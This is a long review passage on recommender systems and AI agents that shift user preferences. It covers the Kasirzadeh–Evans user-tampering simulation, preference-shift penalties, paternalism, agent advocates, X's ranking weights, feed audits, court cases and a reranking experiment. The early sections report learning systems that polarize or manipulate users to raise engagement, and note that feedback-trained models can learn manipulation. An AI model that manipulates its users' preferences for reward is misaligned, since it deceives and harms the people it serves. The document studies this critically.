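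Another response is to justify the agent's choices by the user's permission, as a lawyer acts on a client's instructions. This requires an account of who has authority over the user's attention, which is easier to give than a theory of welfare. It works only if the instructions remain the user's own, and a system that learns from its results may be rewarded for changing them.

### Raising the score by changing the user

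In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a feed shows ten posts on each of two evenings and earns a point for every click. At first the user clicks on 50% of explainers and 30% of quarrels. An evening of explainers does not change these tastes. After an evening of quarrels, the user clicks on 80% of quarrels and only 30% of explainers.

| First evening | Second evening | Clicks the system gets | Clicks if the user had the original tastes throughout | Clicks if the user had the changed tastes throughout |
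|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers | Explainers | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Explainers | Quarrels | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Quarrels | Explainers | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Quarrels | Quarrels | 3 + 8 = 11 | 6 | 16 |

A system that counts only the current evening's clicks shows explainers both times and gets 10 clicks. A system that counts both evenings' clicks gives up two on the first evening to gain three on the second, and gets 11. Nobody told it to make the user quarrelsome, but it does so because that increases total clicks.

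Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed that an algorithm can find such a strategy by itself through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. They say a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

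Their simulated feed made 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts. The most left-wing user in training began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying the user's side, the second quarter mostly showing the other side's posts, and the second half collecting clicks on posts from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on partisans it had not been trained on, but not on the centrist, because it could not shift that user's tastes.

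A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful source, earned about as much. The algorithm therefore gained little by tampering, yet it settled on tampering each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. An auditor checking the feed for political balance might have approved of the second quarter. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that an algorithm will use such an effect if it exists, but not how strongly real people respond.

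An engineer might try to remove the incentive by rewarding the system only for the current evening. That works for the table, but it fails if the quarrels are clickbait. Say the user clicks on 60% of them at first, then feels cheated and clicks on only 20% of anything the next evening. A system rewarded only for the current evening shows clickbait immediately and gets 6 + 2 = 8 clicks. A system that counts both evenings saves the clickbait for the last one, when there are no future clicks to lose, and gets 5 + 6 = 11. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that changing the horizon cannot reliably remove the incentive to influence users.

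### Penalizing the change

Engineers could also penalize the system for changing people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on 7,500 logged sequences of ten interactions to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. Their two baselines were the preferences users started with and the preferences users would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. They rewarded the penalized system for items that users would also have valued under these two sets of preferences.

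We can apply the same idea to the table by adding the clicks the system gets to the clicks it would get if the user still had their original tastes. Two evenings of explainers then score 10 + 10 = 20, and two evenings of quarrels score 11 + 6 = 17, so the system chooses the explainers and does not change the user's tastes.

In the simulation, the long-horizon system scored 7.49 points of engagement without the penalty and 5.28 with it, while a short-sighted system scored 5.71. The order reversed on a total that also counted value under the two baselines. There, the long-horizon system scored 6.33 without the penalty and 16.05 with it, and the short-sighted one scored 9.69. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% of what the long-horizon system scored without the penalty, and few companies would willingly give up that much. They also designed the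 simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they could check the results only because they knew the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform knows for real people.

A more basic problem appears if we replace the explainers in the table with pop songs and the quarrels with opera. The numbers stay the same, but the system that changes the user now looks like a good teacher, and the penalty keeps the user from ever learning to love opera. The 2024 paper also notes that changing the story can make influence look desirable even when the mathematics stays the same.

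That paper compares eight possible objectives, and each has a serious flaw. A system that evaluates every outcome by the preferences a person ends up with can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step, because the new Bob approves. One that uses his initial preferences can trap him in them. It may also push another man, Derek, into the poet's life he longs for and keep him there after he has come to hate it. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without it, which for Bob means doing nothing.

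A language-model agent has no learned incentive to change its users if nobody trains the model on how they later behave. This advantage disappears if the developer starts training on retention or user ratings, since models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate the people who give it. Even without that incentive, the agent has to decide whether to follow a user's recorded preferences or their latest request when the two conflict.

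### Legitimate influence and paternalism

Telling a teacher from a manipulator requires an account of autonomy, a person's capacity to govern themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) describes two kinds of account. On the first, people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognize as their own. This account struggles to explain what went wrong with Bob, who fully endorses his new tastes. On the second, people are autonomous when they understand and respond to the relevant reasons. This can explain what went wrong with Bob if he now ignores evidence, but it requires a line between influences that destroy autonomy and ordinary causes of belief, which is hard to draw without being arbitrary. The paper also warns against imagining a self sealed off from outside influence, since research on the mind gives little support for one.

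*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, offers a workable test. Influence may be acceptable if it helps users towards their own goals, is open, and lets them refuse once they understand it. An opera feed passes if the user asked to broaden their tastes, knows what the agent is doing and can stop it. The political feed in the tampering simulation fails because its users never learn why the other side's posts appear.

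Kanwal and Tran propose formal limits. One caps the total conflict a system may cause over time among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not clearly prefer some readily available alternative. The second limit is weak on its own because the system has shaped the person who is looking back, so they also want safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs.

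Agents should be allowed to influence users in some ways. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that people often consent to having their tastes changed, and that a recommender should learn their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their own preferences change. Users could state these in plain language, such as "get me into opera" or "don't try to change my mind about politics", and some people would want the second rule to apply to every topic. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, many of them because they wanted to make their own decisions.

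Paternalism is overriding what someone wants now for their own good. Suppose a user writes on Sunday, "No celebrity gossip, even if I ask for it," and asks for some on Tuesday night. Carroll and colleagues give a similar case, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. An agent that always gives in makes the user's rule useless, but one that never does lets Sunday's preference override whatever the user wants later.

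A better design would let the user undo the rule, but only after a delay. The agent could remind the user of the rule on Tuesday night and drop it the next morning if the user still wanted to. The user would then decide after having time to reflect, and the overnight delay is hardly paternalism, since the user made the rule. The agent would be paternalistic if it still refused to drop the rule the next morning, or if it enforced a rule the user never made.

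Agents may make up such rules, because users seldom state their second-order preferences and a capable model can guess at them. Brown thinks a recommender would almost have to ask people directly, and that it should also explain why they see what they see. Lazar would allow an agent modest paternalism as long as it is open about it. But openness alone is too weak a condition, since a user may know what the agent is hiding and find it too much trouble to object.

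Consent doesn't resolve every ethical concern either. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's ideas about paternalism and AI, describes a person who can always opt out but has lost the judgement needed to make that choice meaningful. Whether people lose their judgement in this way is an empirical question, but the possibility is a good reason for an agent to let its user browse what it left out, so that the user keeps some practice in choosing.

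### When society's interest and the user's wish conflict

Some wishes affect other people. For example, each person may prefer not to hear opposing views, even though everyone would gain from a public that hears them. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, want designers to borrow from welfare economics, which studies how to divide limited resources for the greatest social benefit. The idea fits because attention is a limited resource. But adding up benefits requires knowing what benefits each person, and Khosrowi and Beck find that this knowledge is missing.

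*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) considers social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It concludes that designers who used voting would still make important moral choices, such as what to put to the vote.

The most defensible rule is for the agent to let its user decide what gets their attention but refuse to help them harm others, much as a lawyer serves a client but may not help with a fraud. Society can pursue its wider interests through measures that apply to everyone, such as funding good journalism or setting rules for the platforms that host public debate. Some users will use such an agent to shut out views they ought to hear. But people have little reason to trust an agent that secretly serves somebody else as well. The tampering simulation gives another reason not to force opposing views on anyone, since in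 that simulation such views were used to polarize people.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

An agent can follow its user only if nobody else controls it. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Lazar, Sayash Kapoor and Noam Kolt compare intermediaries by whether they represent one party or go between several, whose interests they serve, and how much they control what the parties can do. A good lawyer represents one client and acts in that client's interest, while a digital platform goes between users and everyone else, serves its own interests, and largely determines what they can do together.

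They call an agent under such a company's control a platform agent, and expect it to be the default. The big companies already have the users, the data and large AI investments to recoup, while newer ones such as OpenAI hope to become platforms themselves. An agent advocate is controlled by the user and must serve the user's interests. It would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

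Lazar and colleagues think platform agents would be worse than today's feeds. Targeted advertising relies on averages and has little effect on any one person, but an agent that handles someone's messages, shopping and reading would have as much information about them as a close friend does. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that appears to serve people's wishes while gradually shifting them towards its own ends. The quarrel feed in the table does this by accident, but a company could also do it deliberately to sell something. Users would also find it hard to leave, because a new agent would lack years of information about them.

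They also expect today's specialized agents to merge into a universal intermediary, a single assistant between a person and nearly everything digital. Lazar worries that whoever controls such an agent governs its user. Platforms often enforce their rules after the fact, by deleting a post or suspending an account, but an agent can prevent the user from acting at all by declining to carry out a step. Even if the company means well, the user depends on its goodwill. An advocate removes the company's discretion but not all of this power, because the model's developers have still trained it to refuse some requests and favour some answers.

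### Three demands

Lazar and colleagues' first demand is public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. An advocate that runs on a platform's model can lose it whenever the company decides to withdraw access. In 2025, the leading makers of open models, which anyone can download, included Meta and Google, whose licences would probably forbid agents that took revenue from their platforms. Others were Chinese companies that have to follow the Communist Party's rules. Lazar and colleagues therefore want democratic governments to develop public models, and to provide affordable computing power until good agents can run on people's own devices. Their other demands depend on this one, because an advocate needs an independent model before anything else can protect it.

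Lazar and colleagues also call for open interoperability and safety standards. Credentials would show what an agent can do and who answers for it, and shared protocols would let agents from different makers work together. Clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud, collusion and hidden instructions. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do one job while platforms combine many. But Google and Amazon also began with one job, so a rule would have to stop clearinghouses from taking on others.

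The remaining demand is for market regulation. Competition authorities could stop platforms from blocking agents that use the same screens as human visitors, and perhaps require them to give authorized agents a direct data connection. Rules on data portability would let users take their records to a new provider.

This last demand resembles an older proposal to make platforms admit middleware, such as outside ranking systems. Those systems usually needed the platform's behavioural data as well. An agent that can read the ordinary site needs only permission to access it, which is easier for a regulator to grant and to check.

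Critics object that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that a company selling advocates may later find platform agents more profitable, and that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet mostly failed. Lazar and colleagues reply that software can now bypass platforms' restrictions, for example by merging several feeds or linking users of different messaging services in one group chat. This differs from earlier attempts, which had to persuade everyone to move at once. But the software helps only as long as platforms can't block the agents, so the reply depends on regulators meeting the third demand.

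### Collective problems and the case for integration

Lazar and colleagues accept that advocates don't solve problems such as collusion between agents or failures of collective action. They still call advocates a Pareto improvement on the default path, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This goes too far, because an advocate that reads a newspaper's site and leaves out the advertisements helps its user but costs the newspaper money. If most readers do the same, there will be less to read. Lazar and colleagues suggest that agents could buy single articles for small sums and provably forget any they inspect but don't buy. This might work, but publishers would have to trust that the agents had forgotten those articles.

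Platforms can also argue that integrated services are better. They have the data, engineers and security staff to make an agent convenient, and hundreds of millions of people already choose their chatbots over independent ones. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tenneholtz also argue, in *Recommender Ecosystems*, that choosing the best items for each user separately greatly reduces the value users get in the long run, because it ignores how creators and others respond. They work for Google, but their argument should be judged on its merits.

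Suppose 300 people would each rank a small history channel second on most evenings. If every agent always picks its user's first choice, the channel gets no viewers and closes, and all 300 lose something they would have enjoyed on other nights. A system with data on the whole network could send the channel enough viewers to survive, but a personal agent with data only on its own user couldn't detect that the channel is in danger.

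But being able to plan for everyone doesn't give a company a reason to do so. A system that plans far ahead and controls what everyone sees can also profit from changing people's tastes. To separate long-term planning from that incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the recommender into parts that stand for different groups. The parts for creators and society would plan ahead, but the part for the user would not. The user's own agent could take the place of the user's part and decide what reaches them, while the platform looked after the supply of good work. Nobody has shown that this works at scale, and the company would still need a reason to allow it.

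Middleware could address a different collective problem, because many people can share one ranker. A local library or newspaper might run one for its town. Everyone using it would know that their neighbours had seen the same stories, and separate personal agents don't create this common knowledge. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that users, creators and others affected should design recommenders together as full partners. A ranker that belonged to its members could be designed this way, and its members could decide together what deserved the town's attention. The most active members might well come to dominate it, as they do in many clubs. Anyone unhappy with the result could switch to another ranker or go back to a personal agent, provided the platform was required to admit all of them.

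## What published code, audits and court records show about engagement-driven feeds

The case for replacing today's feeds rests partly on what those feeds reward, some of which outsiders can now check. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Researchers have also compared the posts X picks for people with the posts they would otherwise have seen, and lawsuits have forced Meta and TikTok to hand over internal documents. Code can show what a company sets its system to optimize for, and an audit can show what people actually get, but neither is enough to establish whether it harmed them.

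### X's formula

In January 2026, X released code for its For You feed, which users see when they open the app. PPC Land (2026) describes a pipeline that has the usual stages and draws candidate posts both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of X.

The model that scores the candidates is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. A transformer processes a sequence and learns how much each element should affect how it processes the others. X's model processes a sequence of the user's past actions, such as liking one post and replying to another, instead of the pieces of words a language model uses, and predicts what the user will do with each new post. The January version gave 15 probabilities per post, including those of a like, a reply, a repost, a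 block and a report.

X's ranker uses a language model's architecture, but users can't talk to it. In its guide to the code, X (2026) lists the user's history and the candidate posts as the ranker's inputs, and a weighted sum still sets the order. The objective is the same as in older engagement-based rankers, but X's engineers no longer write rules about what makes a post relevant. The network learns that from users' behaviour.

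In May, X added a small trained version of the model so that outsiders could run the process from fetching to ranking. It still withheld the weights, as it had in January "for security reasons". X published them in August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists the main weights.

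| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. X's engineers added a note explaining this the next day, after some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like, so on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

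X counts a reply ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the earlier invented example of a friend's news, an angry quarrel and an explainer. With X's weights for likes and replies, the quarrel still ranks first at 0.225, followed by the friend's news at 0.10 and the explainer at 0.065. The negative weights would move the friend's news ahead of the quarrel if the model predicted that the user was 0.3 percentage points more likely to mark the quarrel "not interested" than the friend's news.

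X's formula therefore counts annoyance only when it makes people press a button. If a user reads a whole quarrel, replies twice and later regrets it, the two replies still count as strong signals in the quarrel's favour.

X makes a few adjustments after computing the sum. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes a discount for repeated authors. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, and the third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X also lifts an occasional post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, and spreads out posts that are too similar. These rules make the feed more varied and give newcomers a small chance, but they don't take into account whether the user would be glad to have seen a post.

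### What the code can't settle

Researchers criticized the January release as incomplete. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X had published a redacted version that nobody could use for real oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, pointed out that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased regardless of the formula that uses it.

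The August release addressed the complaint about the weights and some of the other complaints. It includes the code X uses to train its ranker, and synthetic data for testing that code. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the live model's trained parameters among the things X left out. This omission is large because the model's predictions account for most of the difference between one person's feed and another's. Anyone can now see that a predicted reply has a weight of 5, but only X can see which posts its model expects a given person to reply to.

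Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, thinks the change of model has made bias harder to find. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, he recalls that earlier versions of the code openly singled out Musk's posts and measured Republican and Democratic posts separately. A model that learns from reactions can become biased without any such code. If populists get more replies by making people angry, the model will learn to promote them, even if Musk never asks anyone to program a preference. This is a plausible account of how a slant could arise, but the published code is not enough to establish whether it did.

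Without an outside check, readers also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to verify that the live system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

Even an accurate weight is a poor guide to how many people will see a post. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the effect on audience size could be smaller than double or larger than fourfold, because a higher score moves a post up some people's feeds and their reactions affect later predictions. Only the company could know the actual effect, if it had run an experiment to measure it.

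Single weights are also hard to interpret because they matter only relative to the others. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in early December. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" cancelled about 79 predicted likes, down from about 86. The penalty did grow relative to the weight on a reply between people who follow each other, which stayed at 20. The increase in the penalty alone therefore doesn't show that X became more careful about annoying people.

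Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents two changes Musk announced in October as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. In the December code that Mick read, likes, replies and shares still earned points. X's Grok-based spam check now also labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies don't count towards the rank of a post that has it. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on, because one setting isn't in the public code. If it is on, a language model now helps rank posts in the For You feed.

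Meta has released nothing comparable, so outsiders depend on what its executives choose to tell investors. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that Meta would fit feeds to people's personal goals. In March its finance chief, Susan Li, acknowledged that language models were not yet a big part of ranking. A goal such as learning Spanish or keeping up with old friends comes closer to a considered preference than a click does. The promise would therefore matter a good deal if Meta let goals override predicted engagement, but it doesn't commit Meta to doing so.

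### Comparing the feed with what people chose to follow

Auditors don't need the company's code, because they can examine the posts that users see. But it is hard to find a baseline to compare those posts with. A feed may be full of angry posts because the algorithm promoted them or because the user follows angry people.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two timelines for each participant. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had ready for them and hid the page so that they couldn't read ahead. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they said what they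 thought the author was feeling, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and whether the author was attacking the other side.

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. They report the differences as multiples of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

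| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
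| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings had followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet from the algorithm angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. That shift is noticeable but far too small to turn a calm feed into a furious one. The effect on readers' opinion of the other side is smaller. Milli and colleagues measured it by asking people right after each tweet, and they warn that it may not last.

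The two bottom rows bear most directly on the common criticism that engagement-based ranking gives people what they can't resist instead of what they want. The audit supports this criticism for political tweets but not for tweets in general, where participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline, yet the audit's participants preferred the political tweets that the algorithm passed over.

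As a remedy, Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's choices. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

An agent that follows stated preferences may still show its user hostile posts, because a user can honestly ask for less hostility and then approve of the hostile posts they agree with. Milli and colleagues partly fixed this by putting the less hostile tweet first when two tied on stated preference. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side. It worked because people could only rate tweets yes, indifferent or no, so many tied. An agent that measured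 its user's preferences more finely would find fewer ties and would have to decide how much of the user's satisfaction to give up for civility. The test also had only twenty tweets per person, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so polite posts from the other side may have been scarce.

Each participant saw both sets of tweets on the same day, so differences between people can't explain the result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring formula, however, because the retrieval stage of a feed like For You also adds tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow, and some of the extra anger may have come from those tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Algorithms influence the chronological timeline too, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them.

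### The part that replies play

In a more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for the kind of engagement behind the mismatch. They collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each participant filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, among them tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and the researchers assessed the posts in both feeds on the same values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Posts from the accounts participants followed tended to match their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to go against them.

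Most interactions on X fitted people's values, because people mainly liked and reposted things they agreed with. Replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions, were the exception, because people often replied to object. Stanford University's own account of the research, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, states the finding too broadly when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

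Rare actions can still make up a large share of a weighted sum. If the other 93.2% of interactions were all likes, the weights X published in August 2026 would give replies 6.8 × 5 = 34 points and likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6, so about one interaction in fifteen would supply over 40% of the points. This is a rough illustration, since X may have used other weights in 2024 and reposts count more than likes. But with weights like these, a person who agrees with nearly everything they interact with could still end up with a feed full of posts to argue with.

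Epstein and colleagues observed people's feeds without changing them, so their explanation remains an inference. They propose a loop in which users reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, which could have other explanations. X may carry more right-wing posts overall, or Democrats may be more willing to argue with posts they dislike. Epstein told 404 Media that it would take more research to tell.

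Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts written to make others angry) and that the company knew it. Bier added that X had since boosted the predictor 15-fold for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but didn't say how X measured ragebait.

The fix looks more modest in the published code. In JOPR's reading, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. Among the three invented posts, the friend's news now scores 0.25 and overtakes the stranger's quarrel at 0.225, so the change works as Bier says. The explainer, which this user valued most, is still last. If the friend started the quarrel, that post would score 0.825 and rank first. The change makes strangers less likely to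 provoke users, but friends still have a good reason to do so.

### What ranking teaches people to post

Both audits treat the supply of posts as fixed, although the weights also influence what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this influence gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Clementson uses this argument to reconcile experiments that seem to disagree. Changing the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users barely changed their political attitudes, while an experiment on X shifted some opinions. A platform could make public discussion worse without persuading any of its readers.

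An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose one post in ten is a quarrel, quarrels get twice the views of other posts, and people write next month's posts in proportion to what they saw this month. Quarrels then make up 18% of posts after one month, 31% after two and 47% after three, even though nobody has changed their mind about anything. Real posters adapt more slowly and have other reasons for writing, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but not its speed.

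Clementson's article is a commentary with no new measurements, but the response to X's code suggests that posters do take notice. As soon as the January version appeared, users began circulating advice on how to do well under it. Engadget found one such post with more than 350,000 views, although Thickstun thought nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. Mick's guide to the December code gives similar but better-informed advice, including that a post that fishes for replies may lose the points for them. X presumably built labels for such posts because people were writing them.

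Publishing the weights may speed this up. The public can debate how much a reply should count, but anyone with something to sell can also see that a copied link counts forty times as much as a like. X can change the weights when people exploit them, as it has done repeatedly since August, but then the formula researchers are studying may be out of date by the time they publish.

The effect could also make the audits' figures too low. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with a baseline of the newest tweets from followed accounts. If people had already learned from Twitter's ranking to write angrier tweets by February 2023, that baseline was angrier too, and the true effect of years of engagement-based ranking would be larger than they measured. They raise this possibility in their paper. No comparison of two feeds on the same platform can measure this effect on writers, because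 both feeds show posts by the same people.

### What juries, regulators and internal documents add

Court cases address harm directly. Thousands of families, along with school districts and most US states, have sued the owners of Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat over designs they call addictive. A young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. brought the first of the personal claims to reach a jury, in Los Angeles. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay the larger share.

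American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Meta's lawyers attributed her troubles to her family life and other circumstances, and YouTube's argued that it is closer to television than to a social network. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and California law allows that finding even when other causes contributed. The verdict therefore concerns one person and the combined effect of many features, and it doesn't show how she would have fared with the same app and a different ranking formula.

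In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its services were for children. That penalty is larger, but the case is less relevant to feeds because it centered on Meta's statements and the sexual exploitation of minors.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their designs create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, so the European Commission can act without tracing an injury to a particular user. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken these rules. It objected to the combination of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender, and thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. The findings concern what the Commission thinks TikTok should have examined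 and prevented, which requires less proof than showing that the feed made people ill.

The internal documents are in some ways the better evidence, because companies run experiments that outsiders can't. Faulty redaction made filings in a Kentucky lawsuit readable in 2024. They describe TikTok's test of a prompt that encourages teenagers to stop after an hour. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok complained that the filings quoted its documents selectively. The small drop doesn't prove that teenagers can't stop, but it weakens the defence that the company had given them an effective way to do so.

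According to a brief that plaintiffs in the federal litigation made public in November 2025, Meta found in an internal study that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta then dropped the research because it disliked the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed and people who already believed Facebook was bad for them may have felt better because they expected to. That is a fair objection to any study in which people know what they are giving up. Even if the result is right, participants gave up all of Facebook, including friends' news and quarrels, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from a week without its ranking.

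## Field experiments that changed the ranking

To study ranking alone, researchers keep people on a platform and change the order of posts for a randomly chosen group. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to sixth place or lower cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, but didn't change how relevant, trustworthy or well made it seemed. Few participants named position as a reason for their choice. Ranking therefore affects what people read, and field experiments test whether it also changes how they feel and what they believe.

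### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Experiments on real feeds used to require the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank people's X feeds without that help. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

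Piccardi and colleagues looked for posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, which they divided into eight kinds. Examples are dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, opposition to any cooperation between the parties, and refusal to accept facts that favour the other side. The reranking worked like this:

1. When a participant opened the For You feed, X sent a batch of about 35 posts, and the extension passed them to the researchers' server.
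2. A small, fast classifier picked out the political posts.
3. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 checked each political post for the eight attitudes and gave it a point for each one it found. A post with four points or more counted as hostile.
4. The server moved each hostile post down by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with five points therefore dropped 150 places.
5. The extension showed the new order, after a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

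The median participant saw 94 posts a day, so few people would have scrolled far enough to find a post that had dropped 150 places. But the researchers didn't delete any posts. One of them, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that they were cautious about deletion because of concerns about censorship. X still chose which posts to send, so the system was a recommender assisted by a language model, not an agent.

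In a parallel experiment, the server added hostile posts to people's feeds, taken from those X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same politics. Both experiments had a control group whose posts went through the same server and came back in their original order. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer during the 2024 election campaign. The study ran for ten days, but the treatment covered only the last seven.

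Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in a survey the day after the experiment and in short questions among the posts. They also answered questions in the feed about their emotions.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
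| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

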